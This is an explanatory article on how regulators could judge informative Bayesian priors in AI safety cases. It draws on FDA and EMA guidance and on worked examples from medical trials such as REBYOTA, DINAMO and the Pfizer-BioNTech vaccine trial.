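# Informative Priors and Bayesian Evidence in the Regulatory Approval of AI Safety Cases

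## What safety cases, approval decisions and Bayesian evidence are

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical installations write safety cases for their regulators, and since about 2024 researchers, governments and some AI developers have worked on safety cases for the most capable AI systems. Some of the evidence comes from testing the system itself, and the rest comes from results for earlier versions, knowledge of how the developer trained the system, and expert judgement. Bayesian statistics expresses the second kind of evidence as a probability distribution called the prior. An informative prior includes outside evidence or judgement strong enough to affect the result, and it can turn a fail into a pass. A regulator who has to approve an AI system therefore needs to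 decide how much the developer's prior may influence the result.

### Contents of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four components, and illustrate each with a sketch of a case for a large language model:

- The objective is the safety requirement that the system has to meet. In the sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below 1 in 10 million.
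- The argument is the set of claims which, if they are all true, together imply that the system meets the objective. The sketch uses an "inability argument", which holds that the model lacks the capabilities it would need to cause serious harm.
- The evidence supports the claims. It includes evaluation results, reports from outside testers who tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, consultations with experts, and forecasts of how far users could improve the model after release.
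- The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access to the model and which safeguards are running. The sketch allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

A safety case differs from a file of test reports or a list of good practices because it makes an argument. Buhl and colleagues insist that the argument's conclusion must concern an outcome (the risk is low enough), and that showing the developer ran the best available tests is not enough. For the same reason, a safety case differs from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. A framework is a company-wide policy that sets thresholds at which the company promises extra precautions, while a safety case covers one system and its writer also has to justify the thresholds.

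*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as a bridge from what people know or assume to the claim they want to establish. A Bayesian calculation is an argument from a count of failures to a claim such as "the failure probability is below the limit", and the prior is one of its assumptions. The prior therefore needs its own evidence, as the test results do.

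### Origins and criticism

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). At that time, companies elsewhere in energy, petrochemicals and transport assured safety by following specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push companies to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. They later spread to defence, aerospace, software and self-driving vehicles. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys, and most later authors repeat or adapt the definition from its Defence Standard 00-56.

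There is little evidence that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that few empirical studies exist, partly because serious accidents are too rare to compare. Critics within safety engineering have long warned that safety cases can give false assurance, because they are hard to write well and it is difficult to tell when one is bad. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a document produced to confirm a decision already made.

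Government work on AI safety cases started in Britain. In 2024 the body now called the AI Security Institute announced in *Safety cases at AISI* that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than those of the time. It judged that nobody could yet write a full one for such models, because the methods for measuring and limiting their risks depended on open research questions. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, object that AI researchers have since mostly written safety cases around the moment of release, to explain why tests found nothing alarming. In the older industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system goes out of service. The York group gives the example of an aircraft engine, which is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, with the tests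 before release as one step among many.

This dispute matters for priors because a prior can include knowledge of how a system was built, and a safety case that engineers have maintained since the start of development would contain dated records of that process. However, Lee and colleagues point out that classical safety cases relied on fixed specifications and predictable components, whereas developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it. Knowledge of the design therefore supports weaker conclusions about a language model than about an engine.

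### Who writes, who reviews and who approves

The developer writes the safety case, and a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it. The case then goes to the decision-maker, which may be a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and decides. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

Outside AI, the strongest form of control is approval before release. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, as Buhl and colleagues describe, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. Several weaker arrangements use the same document:

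- Under a reporting duty, the developer sends the case to a regulator that has no power to stop the release. The regulator learns from it and can build up expertise.
- Under later inspection, officials or a court open the case after release, for example to decide whether the developer was negligent.
- In an audit, an independent body checks the case and reports on it. The decision stays with someone else.
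- Under self-certification, the developer's own staff review the case and its own management approves it.

The arrangement affects how well a regulator can control or check the choice of prior. A regulator with approval power can require the prior to be settled before testing begins. An inspector who arrives after testing needs records to tell whether the developer chose the prior before seeing the results. Under self-certification, the same company chooses the prior, runs the tests and interprets the outcome. AI statutes and codes differ in which of these powers they give regulators.

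### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior is the probability distribution that an analyst gives to an unknown quantity before seeing the new data. The likelihood is the statistical model that gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of that quantity. Bayes' theorem combines the two to give the posterior. These definitions agree with those in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

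An invented example needs only whole numbers. A building inspector receives smoke alarms in large batches. In a sound batch, 9 alarms out of 10 work. In a faulty batch, only 5 out of 10 work. Past records cover 1,000 batches from this supplier, of which 800 were sound and 200 faulty. The inspector takes two alarms at random from a new batch, and both work. The chance of this result is 81 in 100 for a sound batch (9/10 × 9/10) and 25 in 100 for a faulty one (5/10 × 5/10). Applied to 1,000 batches like those in the records, these chances give the following counts:

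| | All batches | Both alarms work | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 800 | 648 | 152 |
| Faulty | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 698 | 302 |

The prior probability that the new batch is faulty is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The likelihood consists of the two chances, 81% and 25%. Once both alarms have worked, only the 698 batches in the middle column remain relevant, and 50 of them are faulty. The posterior probability of a faulty batch is 50/698, or about 7%. In symbols, with F for "faulty" and D for the data, Bayes' theorem reads

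P(F | D) = P(D | F) × P(F) / P(D) = (0.25 × 0.20) / 0.698 ≈ 0.07.

In a safety case the unknown quantity is usually a failure probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1, so the prior is a curve over that range. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every point and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The analyst can then use the resulting curve to calculate the probability that the risk is below the limit, or a credible interval, which is a range that contains the true value with a stated posterior probability such as 95%.

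### What a p-value answers

Most regulatory statistics is frequentist, meaning that it describes how often a procedure would give certain results in the long run and assigns no probability to the hypothesis. Its best-known quantity is the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis under test were true. In the smoke alarm example, if the hypothesis under test is that the batch is faulty, the p-value is 25%, because a quarter of faulty batches would produce two working alarms.

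The p-value of 25% is the probability that a faulty batch would do this well, while the posterior of 7% is the probability that a batch that did this well is faulty. An inspector deciding whether to install the alarms would like to know the posterior, but it depends on the supplier's records. If the records had shown 500 sound and 500 faulty batches, the same two working alarms would leave a 24% probability of a faulty batch (125 out of 530). With 200 sound and 800 faulty batches, the probability would be 55% (200 out of 362). The p-value would stay at 25% in both cases because it isn't calculated from the records. A posterior is only as trustworthy as its prior, and here a supplier who could choose which records to show would have a good deal of control over the result.

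### Type I error when the hypothesis is "unsafe"

A Type I error occurs when a statistical test rejects a true hypothesis. In a drug trial, the hypothesis is normally that the drug does not work, so a Type I error means concluding that an ineffective drug works. In a safety assessment, the hypothesis to reject is that the system is unsafe, meaning that its risk is at or above the regulator's limit. The Type I error rate is then the long-run share of unsafe systems that pass.

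The direction of the test determines whether a system with little evidence is approved or rejected. If the hypothesis were "the system is safe" and a system passed unless the tests refuted it, a developer could improve its chances of approval by testing less, and a system with no tests would pass. Starting from "the system is unsafe" removes that incentive and matches the presumption behind safety cases. Among unsafe systems, those exactly at the limit are the most likely to be approved, because systems with higher risks fail more tests. A regulator who keeps the error rate acceptable at the limit therefore keeps it acceptable for all riskier systems.

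Readers of Bayesian results often confuse the Type I error rate with the share of passed batches that are faulty. If the inspector passes every batch in which both alarms work, 50 of the 200 faulty batches pass, so the Type I error rate is 25%. Among the 698 batches that pass, 50 are faulty, which is 7%. The FDA makes the same distinction in its 2026 draft. Frequentists count false positives among the cases where the null hypothesis is true, while Bayesians count them among the positive conclusions. A developer could truthfully report "a 7% chance of error" for a rule that passes a quarter of all faulty batches. The rule also rejects 152 of the 800 sound batches, or 19%, and any stricter pass mark would raise that share.

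### Why the prior matters so much for AI

With plenty of data, the choice of prior often makes little difference. If the inspector had tested ten alarms and all had worked, even the worst of the three supplier records would leave only about a 1% probability of a faulty batch. Severe AI failures are different because the risk limits are low and the tests are few in comparison. If the true risk were exactly at the sketched objective of 1 in 10 million per year, a system would have to operate for about 30 million years before the probability of a clean record fell to 5%. No developer can gather such evidence directly, so the support has to come from elsewhere, and a Bayesian analyst's choice of prior will still noticeably affect the result.

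The developer holds most of that other knowledge, such as results from earlier models and problems its staff ran into during training. Buhl and colleagues note that developers learn about their systems earlier than regulators do and in more detail, and that some of this knowledge is hard to pass on even when the law requires disclosure. A regulator that ignores all of it may demand more testing than anyone can do, but accepting all of it lets the developer, which profits from approval, supply a large part of the evidence as a number.

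### The regulatory documents

Drug regulators have faced this problem for longer than AI regulators, and four of their documents come up repeatedly in discussions of priors.

- The FDA's guidance on Bayesian statistics in trials of medical devices dates from 2010. FDA guidance in general contains recommendations and creates no legal duties.
- The FDA's draft for drugs and biological products appeared in January 2026, with comments due by 13 March according to the Federal Register (2026). The FDA had promised such a draft as part of an agreement with industry on user fees. The FDA labels it "not for implementation", and no final version appears to have followed by October 2026. Even a final version would not bind the agency or the companies.
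- The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) is an earlier step still. The agency's committee for human medicines adopted it for consultation on 19 January 2026. It contains a list of open questions, among them how much weight a prior may carry against new data and what to do when borrowing from outside data means losing control of the Type I error rate. The agency plans a draft reflection paper for September 2027 and the final one for June 2028.
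- E20 is a guideline on adaptive trials, in which researchers may change the design partway through according to rules they fixed in advance. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, and it includes a discussion of Bayesian methods. The ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a consultation draft of 25 June 2025, which the FDA issued in September 2025 as a non-binding draft of its own. The only final guideline in Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, an account of the council's June 2026 assembly, concerns good clinical practice, so E20 was apparently still a draft.

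All four concern medical products. In its 2024 list of the evidence it expected in AI safety cases, the AI Security Institute included experiments, mathematical arguments and failed attempts to break the safeguards, but did not discuss priors. One obvious difference when applying the medical documents to AI is that a company borrowing from an earlier trial of its drug is usually testing the same molecule, while an AI developer borrowing from tests of its previous model is testing a different system.

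## How informative priors are built from earlier evidence

A developer that wants tests of its previous model to count toward approval of a new one has to turn those tests into a prior, and several of the choices it makes in doing so affect whether the new model passes. The FDA's 2026 draft sets out the steps for drug companies. A company first looks for all the relevant evidence and judges its quality and relevance. It then chooses a statistical model that connects the old data to the new trial, decides how far to discount the old data, and measures how strongly the prior affects the result.

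Suppose a regulator will accept an AI system only if its probability of a harmful failure is below 0.005 per test. The developer's previous model failed 2 of 2,000 tests, and its new model has failed 0 of 300. The analyst starts from a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The developer and the regulator have to agree on how much the 2,000 old tests should count as evidence about the new model.

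### Finding and judging the evidence

The FDA accepts many kinds of source, including earlier trials, laboratory data, health records and expert consensus. A company should write down its criteria for including studies before searching for them, as researchers do for a systematic review. It should also look for evidence that the drug works less well than hoped, and explain what it did to prevent "preferential selection of favorable studies". The FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) gives the same warning, and suggests checking whether the chosen studies are representative and the company's reasons for including or excluding each one.

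Picking only the most favorable earlier results biases a prior even when every result is genuine. Suppose a developer has tested five earlier models that all have the same true failure rate. One of them will usually look best by chance, and a prior built from that one alone will understate the risk. Partly for this reason, the FDA sees an advantage in fixing the method of borrowing before the company knows the results of the trials it will borrow from. An AI developer will usually know its old results already, so a reviewer would need the full list of earlier tests instead.

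The company then judges how much each source can contribute. The FDA's draft names these factors:

- The data have to be reliable enough for the decision. Trials that a company ran for regulators usually are, while health records and similar sources may need extra checks.
- The old study should resemble the new one in its patients, its treatment conditions, the outcome it measured and the way it measured it.
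- Recent data are more relevant than old data, especially if standard medical care has changed in the meantime.
- A randomised comparison is safer to borrow than a result from a single group. The difference between drug and placebo often carries over to a new trial better than the success rate of either group does.
- Records for individual patients let analysts check for differences between the studies and adjust for them, which published averages often do not.

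The company also has to explain why it needs to borrow from earlier evidence. Most proposals for informative priors have concerned children and rare diseases, where researchers cannot easily recruit more patients.

### Connecting the old data to the new

The simplest model pools old and new patients as if they had all taken part in one trial. According to the FDA's 2010 guidance, patients in an earlier study are rarely similar enough for this. A weaker assumption is that the studies, rather than the patients, are exchangeable, so analysts can treat the true rates in the studies as draws from one common distribution. For example, suppose two earlier trials of a device had adverse event rates of 0.05 and 0.07. A new trial is exchangeable with them if analysts have no reason beforehand to expect its rate to fall below, between or above those two figures.

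The FDA wants several professions to agree on this. Clinicians should be unable to predict which trial will show better results. Engineers should be satisfied that changes in the device's design or manufacture will not affect its performance much, and statisticians should agree on the model.

If the specialists expect a difference, the analyst can sometimes build it into the model. The FDA mentions a planned trial in children with multiple sclerosis whose designers modelled how the relapse rate changes with age, which made the adult data more relevant. If there is reliable evidence of how biased the old data are, the model can include a term for the bias. In both cases the company needs evidence about the difference. Some doubt usually remains after the adjustment, and the analyst allows for it by discounting the old data.

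### The power prior

For a failure rate p, the most convenient prior is a beta distribution. Its curve, written Beta(a, b), is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

After x failures in n tests, Bayes' theorem turns a Beta(a, b) prior on the failure rate into Beta(a + x, b + n − x), so a and b work like running counts of failures and successes. In the invented example, the new model's 300 tests without a failure turn the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), into Beta(1, 301). The probability that the failure rate is below 0.005 is then 1 − 0.995^301, or about 0.78.

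A power prior adds the old data at reduced weight. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a fixed power δ between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the starting prior:

prior(p) ∝ likelihood(old data | p)^δ × starting prior(p).

The power δ is the discount factor, the weight of one borrowed observation relative to one new observation. For test counts, the analyst multiplies the old counts by δ. With a discount factor of 0.1, the previous model's 2 failures in 2,000 tests count as 0.2 failures in 200 tests, and the prior becomes Beta(1.2, 200.8). The table compares this with no borrowing and full borrowing.

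| Discount factor | Prior | Probability that the rate is below 0.005, before testing | Posterior after 0 failures in 300 | Same probability, after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no borrowing) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.005 | Beta(1, 301) | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | Beta(1.2, 200.8) | 0.55 | Beta(1.2, 500.8) | 0.89 |
| 1 (full borrowing) | Beta(3, 1999) | 0.997 | Beta(3, 2299) | 0.999 |

With full borrowing, the probability is already 0.997 before anyone has tested the new model, and the 300 tests barely change it. The FDA describes the same problem in trials with children. If a company used its adult results without a discount, those results alone would already meet the usual success criteria and would often overwhelm the results of the trial in children. The FDA therefore considers it more reasonable in many cases to centre the prior on the benefit seen in adults but give it a wider spread.

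To check for this, the FDA's 2010 device guidance recommends that the company calculate the probability of its claim from the prior alone. This probability "should not be too high", and in particular it should be lower than the posterior probability the trial needs to succeed. If the regulator in the example required a posterior probability of 0.95, full borrowing would fail the check and a discount factor of 0.1 would pass it. The FDA decides case by case what else counts as too high.

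### Priors that respond to disagreement

The power prior is easy to calculate and explain, but its discount is static, meaning that the analyst borrows the same amount whatever the new tests show. Other methods are dynamic and borrow less when there is prior-data conflict, which means that the new data would be surprising if the prior were right. The simplest of these is the mixture prior. It combines an informative component, built from the old data, with a vague one:

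prior(p) = w × informative(p) + (1 − w) × vague(p).

The weight w can be read as the probability that the old data apply to the new case. New data change this weight. If m₁ is the probability that the informative component gave to the observed result before testing, and m₀ the probability that the vague component gave to it, the new weight is

w × m₁ / (w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₀).

In the invented example, suppose the analyst gives equal weight to Beta(3, 1999), which includes all the old tests, and to the uniform Beta(1, 1). The next table gives the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 0.005 for the actual result and for two worse ones: three failures in 300 tests (1%, twice the limit) and six failures in 300 tests (2%, four times the limit).

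| Failures in 300 new tests | No borrowing | Discount factor 0.1 | Full borrowing | Mixture, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

Full borrowing would give a probability of 0.97 that the new model meets the limit, even though its failure rate in its own tests was twice that limit. The mixture handles six failures well, because the weight on the old data falls from 0.5 to about 0.03. With three failures, however, the weight rises to 0.81. The uniform component spreads its probability evenly over every possible result from 0 to 300 failures, so it gives three failures a lower probability than the informative component does. A mixture prior therefore protects against a large conflict but may hide a moderate one. A regulator can learn little from the description "dynamic" until someone has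 calculated a table like this for the proposed weights.

A hierarchical model is the usual way to represent exchangeable studies. For failure counts in several model versions, numbered j, it could take this form:

failures in version j ~ Binomial(tests in version j, p_j)

log(p_j / (1 − p_j)) ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

The first line describes chance variation among the tests of one version. The second line treats the versions' true failure rates, on a logarithmic scale, as draws from a common distribution with centre μ and spread τ. In the simplest case, with normally distributed results, the estimate for one version is a weighted average of its own result and the common centre. The weight on the common centre is s² / (s² + τ²), where s is the standard error of the version's own result. If τ is zero, all versions share a single pooled estimate, and if τ is very large, each version's estimate depends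 almost entirely on its own tests.

The analyst normally estimates τ from the data, so borrowing decreases as the versions' results diverge. According to the FDA's 2010 guidance, very different results lead to no borrowing, and the analysis can become more conservative than one without the prior. Estimating τ works best with at least three studies. With one earlier study and one new one, the data contain little information about τ, so the analyst's prior for τ largely determines how much to borrow. A developer with a single earlier model is in that position, and a regulator would have to examine the prior for τ as closely as it would a discount factor.

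Other methods, such as elastic priors, are more flexible. An elastic prior measures how similar the old and new data are, then uses a function to convert that similarity into a degree of borrowing between 0 and 1. The FDA notes that analysts can choose from a very wide range of functions, which makes any particular choice harder to justify. For every method, the company has to defend the numbers that control the borrowing. The FDA suggests that a formal survey of expert opinion may help in some cases.

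### Measuring the influence of the prior

Weights, powers and spreads are hard to compare. Effective sample size puts them on a common scale by giving the number of new observations that would carry as much information as the prior. For Beta(a, b), the usual measure is a + b. In the invented example, the prior with a discount factor of 0.1 has an effective sample size of 202, with 2 from the uniform starting prior and 200 from tests of the old model. By comparison, the new model has 300 tests. With full borrowing, the prior's effective sample size is 2,002.

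Statisticians have proposed several definitions, and they can disagree. The FDA's 2010 guidance uses the formula

effective sample size = n × V₁ / V₂,

where n is the size of the new trial, V₁ is the variance of the estimate without borrowing, and V₂ is its variance with borrowing. Subtracting n gives the number of borrowed patients. If that number is larger than the trial itself, the guidance warns, the prior may be too informative.

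For a discount factor of 0.1 in the invented example, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 689 tests, of which about 389 are borrowed. That is nearly twice the 200 found by adding up the parameters, and it is over the warning level of 300. The formula gives a higher number because the variance of a failure rate depends on the rate itself. The old data lower the estimated rate from 0.0033 to 0.0024, and the formula counts the smaller variance at the lower rate as extra information. A regulator that limits the effective sample size therefore needs to specify the formula as well as the limit.

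The FDA's 2026 draft recommends reporting the effective sample size over the whole plausible range of outcomes, along with its mean and maximum. For dynamic priors, the company should recalculate it after the trial, because the amount of borrowing depends on the data. The draft also recommends reporting the same figures under a vague prior, so reviewers can see how much the old data contributed.

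### REBYOTA: borrowing from an earlier trial of the same product

REBYOTA is a treatment made from donated stool, given as a single rectal dose after antibiotics to prevent another infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. Slides from an FDA advisory committee meeting describe a plan for two phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally come before approval, with about 300 patients each. Recruitment was difficult, so the FDA and the developer, Rebiotix, agreed to redesign one of them as a Bayesian trial that borrowed data from phase 2.

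The American College of Gastroenterology reports that in phase 2 the treatment succeeded in 66.7% of patients after one dose, compared with 45.4% on placebo, with 44 patients in each group. The review article *Controversies in the Prevention and Treatment of Clostridioides difficile Infection in Adults* reports that the phase 3 trial had 180 patients on the treatment and 87 on placebo. Success meant eight weeks without diarrhoea from the infection. The phase 3 success rates were 71.2% and 62.4%, so the advantage over placebo shrank from 21 percentage points to 9.

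A hierarchical model combining the two trials estimated success rates of 70.6% for the treatment and 57.5% for placebo, a difference of 13 points. Including the phase 2 data lowered the placebo estimate by about 5 points and the treatment estimate by less than 1. Borrowing made the product look better mainly because patients on placebo had done worse in the earlier trial.

A company announcement carried by Business Wire (2021) gave slightly different estimates, 70.4% and 58.1%, and a 98.6% posterior probability that the treatment was superior, above the 97.5% the trial needed. A rough calculation from the phase 3 percentages alone, with a flat prior, gives about 92%, so the trial would probably have missed its criterion without the phase 2 data. The two sets of estimates probably differ because analysts used different versions of the phase 2 data. An FDA briefing document describes one analysis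 that aligned these data with the phase 3 definitions and another that used the non-final data from the design stage.

The FDA approved REBYOTA in 2022. *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Wang, 2022) records the review committee's recommendation, which covered adults who had finished antibiotic treatment for a recurrent infection. The conditions for borrowing were close to ideal because both trials were randomised and blinded and compared the same product with placebo, but their placebo success rates differed by 17 points. The model also had to estimate the variation between studies from only two studies, and the prior for that variation matters most when there are so few.

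### Two diabetes drugs: borrowing from adults for children

The second case took a larger step, from adults to children. The DINAMO trial tested empagliflozin and linagliptin, two established drugs for adults with type 2 diabetes, in 157 patients aged 10 to 17. After 26 weeks, the researchers compared the change in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, with the change on placebo. Sailer, Neubacher and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked for the drugs' manufacturer, Boehringer Ingelheim, describe the borrowing analysis in *Pharmacometrics-Enhanced Bayesian Borrowing for Pediatric Extrapolation*.

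Before the researchers knew the results, they found that HbA1c varied much more between patients than they had assumed, with a standard deviation of 1.65 percentage points instead of 0.9. The trial was therefore likely to miss a real effect of the expected size. The team had planned a supporting analysis that would borrow from earlier trials, and built its prior in several steps:

- They fitted models of how each drug moves through the body and lowers HbA1c, using 22 earlier trials, 20 of them in adults.
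- They used the models to simulate patients with the characteristics of the children in DINAMO, such as their weight, kidney function and other medicines. The predicted effects were −1.02 points for empagliflozin and −0.64 for linagliptin.
- They widened the predictions. The simulated effect of empagliflozin had a standard deviation of only 0.06, which would have counted as more than 1,000 patients per group. Experts on the trial's steering committee thought that the predictions deserved the weight of at most 100.
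- They added a vague component. After feedback from the FDA, the effective sample size of the whole prior could not exceed the size of a treatment group in the trial, about 52 patients. A weight of 0.65 on the informative component gave 51.

For empagliflozin the resulting prior was

0.65 × Normal(−1.02, 0.229²) + 0.35 × Normal(−1.02, 2.29²).

The prior probability that the drug beats placebo was 0.89 for empagliflozin and 0.86 for linagliptin. The analysis required 0.975 for success, so neither drug could succeed on the adult data alone.

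| | Empagliflozin | Linagliptin |
|---|---|---|
| Effect predicted from earlier trials | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Effect observed in DINAMO (95% confidence interval) | −0.84 (−1.50 to −0.19) | −0.34 (−0.99 to 0.30) |
| Posterior effect (95% credible interval) | −0.95 (−1.35 to −0.53) | −0.51 (−0.92 to −0.05) |
| Posterior probability of beating placebo | over 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Smallest weight on the informative component that meets the criterion | 0 | 0.542 |

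The trial showed an effect for empagliflozin without any borrowing, and the earlier data only narrowed the interval. For linagliptin, the trial alone did not show an effect, but the analysis with borrowing did. Any weight below 0.542 would have reversed that conclusion. Sailer and colleagues point out that they fixed the weight at 0.65 before seeing the results. They also argue that an uninformative prior for linagliptin would leave out the many trials in which the drug worked in adults. Fixing the weight in advance rules out that they chose it to fit the data. However, they arrived at 0.65 by using the largest effective sample size the FDA allowed, so the weight does not measure how likely adult results are to apply to children.

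The mixture also did little to protect against the weaker result. The children's response to linagliptin was about half the predicted one, but the trial was so imprecise that the difference was only one standard error. Applying the updating formula to the published figures raises the weight on the informative part of the mixture from 0.65 to about 0.89. Sailer and colleagues report a posterior effective sample size of 128 patients per group for each drug. Subtracting the 52 who took part leaves about 76 borrowed patients, well above the 51 agreed at the start. In a small trial, a dynamic prior may therefore gain influence when the new result is merely too imprecise to contradict it.

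The FDA's reviewers accepted the adult data as relevant because the disease works similarly in children and adults, although it progresses differently. The FDA describes the analyses that borrowed adult data as supportive. The main analysis of DINAMO did not borrow, so readers can compare the results with and without the adult data. Borrowing raised the risk of approving a drug that does not work, but the researchers considered the higher risk acceptable.

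### What an AI developer could borrow

Medical devices are a closer comparison for AI than drugs, because manufacturers release them in successive versions. The FDA's 2010 guidance explains that good prior information often exists for devices, since their effects are usually physical and local, and results for one generation can predict the next if the modifications are minor. AI developers cannot easily tell whether a modification is minor in this sense, because a small change in training may alter behaviour in places where nobody intended it. The factors in the FDA's 2026 draft still suggest what a developer would have to show for each kind of earlier evidence:

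- Results from earlier models are the counterpart of earlier trials. They are relevant if both models faced the same tasks, with the same tools and safeguards, and if the developer counted failures in the same way. The developer should also explain what changed in training and why this should not affect the failures in question. If the new model is more capable, reviewers may expect some failures to become more likely, and then the two models are not exchangeable for those failures without an adjustment.
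- Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. They are close relatives of the final model, but their relevance depends on which stages of training came afterwards. A copy saved before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests says little about how often the released model refuses. Repeating the same 200 tests on ten checkpoints also provides much less information than 2,000 separate tests would.
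- Safeguard tests measure parts of the system outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. They carry over best when the filter is unchanged and the new model's answers resemble those that the filter handled before. The people who tried to get past it should have had as much skill, time and access as the attackers whom the safety case considers. Old results lose value as attackers find new methods.
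- Similar deployments provide the largest numbers, in the way that health records do in medicine. They are relevant if the users, the tasks and the system's permissions are alike, and if the developer would have noticed the failures. A million conversations without a reported failure are weak evidence when nobody was looking for failures.

An AI developer that has kept its previous model can run it on the new tests and score both models in the same way, whereas a drug company cannot repeat an old trial with new measurements. Differences in test difficulty or scoring then cannot explain a gap between the models. The developer also gets a direct comparison of the old and new models, similar to the placebo comparisons that the FDA prefers to borrow. In the invented example, if the previous model failed several of the same 300 tests, this would suggest that the new tests are harder than the old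 ones and that the record of 2 failures in 2,000 is too favourable a starting point.

The FDA's question about why a company needs to borrow is harder for AI developers to answer, because they can often run 300 more automated tests in a short time, whereas researchers often cannot find another 300 children with a rare disease. The case for borrowing is stronger where each test is expensive, for example when specialists spend days attacking the system's safeguards, or where the limit is so low that no feasible number of tests would be enough.

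## How regulators set the standard a Bayesian result must meet

A Bayesian analysis produces a posterior distribution, and a regulator has to turn that distribution into a decision. The usual tool is a success criterion, a rule fixed before testing that states which results count as a pass. The FDA writes it in its 2026 draft as

Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is the posterior probability that the company has to exceed. If lower values are better, the criterion becomes Pr(d < a) > c, and this is the version that fits a safety case. In the invented example, d is the new model's probability of a harmful failure per test and a is the regulator's limit of 0.005. Suppose the regulator sets c, the pass mark, at 0.95.

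The prior affects how strict this pass mark is. If all 2,000 tests of the previous model count at full weight, the new model can fail up to 3 of 300 new tests and still pass. The posterior probability is above 0.95 after 3 failures but falls to 0.94 after 4. With the uniform prior, the new model needs 597 tests without a failure to pass.

| | Full borrowing | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the new model | 300 | 597 |
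| Failures allowed | 3 | 0 |
| Chance that a model exactly at the limit passes | 93% | 5% |

Both columns use the same limit and the same pass mark, but the Type I error rate is 93% in one and 5% in the other. A regulator therefore cannot judge a pass mark without knowing the prior used with it. The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c.

### Calibration to the Type I error rate

In frequentist drug trials, companies almost always choose the criterion so that the chance of any false positive among the main claims is at most 0.025, counting only errors in the drug's favour. Calibration applies the same standard to a Bayesian trial. The company sets a at zero to show that its drug beats the alternative, or at the largest shortfall the regulator will accept to show only that the drug is not much worse. It then finds the value of c that keeps the error rate at 0.025.

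For simple designs, statisticians can calculate the false positive rate with algebra. For complicated ones, they simulate many trials of a drug that does not work and count how many meet the success criterion. They then simulate trials of a drug that does work to estimate the power, which is the probability that an effective drug meets the criterion. If either figure is unsatisfactory, they change the criterion, the number of patients or the prior and run the simulations again.

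The FDA considers calibration appropriate when a company uses Bayesian methods to manage a complex trial rather than to bring in outside evidence. It may also be appropriate when the prior contains no relevant information. The resulting hybrid design combines a Bayesian analysis with a frequentist pass mark. The European Medicines Agency's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025) describes a small example, the Glo-BNHL trial, which tests new treatments for a childhood lymphoma with only about 30 eligible patients a year worldwide. A treatment needs a posterior probability above 0.80 after 15 patients to continue, and above 0.95 after 30 to succeed. The designers confirmed that these thresholds controlled the Type I error rate.

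### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial

The best-known hybrid design is that of the 2020 trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine. Investigators gave more than 43,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, in equal groups, and counted cases of Covid-19. Vaccine efficacy (VE) is the proportion by which the vaccine reduces the risk of disease. The companies had to show that VE was above 30%, so a was 30%.

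Because the groups were the same size, the analysts could work with a single number, the share of all cases that occur in the vaccine group:

θ = (1 − VE) / (2 − VE).

If a vaccine has no effect, half of all cases occur in the vaccine group. At 30% efficacy there are 0.7 cases in the vaccine group for every case in the placebo group, so the vaccine group's share of cases, θ, is 0.7/1.7, or 0.412. The prior for θ was Beta(0.700102, 1), whose mean is this value. Under this prior, the vaccine had about a 54% probability of exceeding 30% efficacy. The prior's effective sample size was only 1.7 cases.

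The plan allowed the investigators to look at the data several times. The vaccine would succeed at an interim analysis if the posterior probability of an efficacy above 30% was greater than 0.995, and at the final analysis if it was greater than 0.986. Both thresholds are above 0.975 because each extra look gives an ineffective vaccine another chance to pass by luck. Together they held the overall Type I error rate at 2.5%. At the planned total of 164 cases, the vaccine would have passed with up to 53 cases in the vaccine group, which corresponds to an observed efficacy of about 52%.

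The investigators published the final analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2020. Participants without signs of earlier infection had 170 cases, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The posterior was therefore Beta(8.700102, 163). The estimated efficacy was 95%, with a 95% credible interval from 90.3% to 97.6%, and the posterior probability of an efficacy above 30% was over 0.9999.

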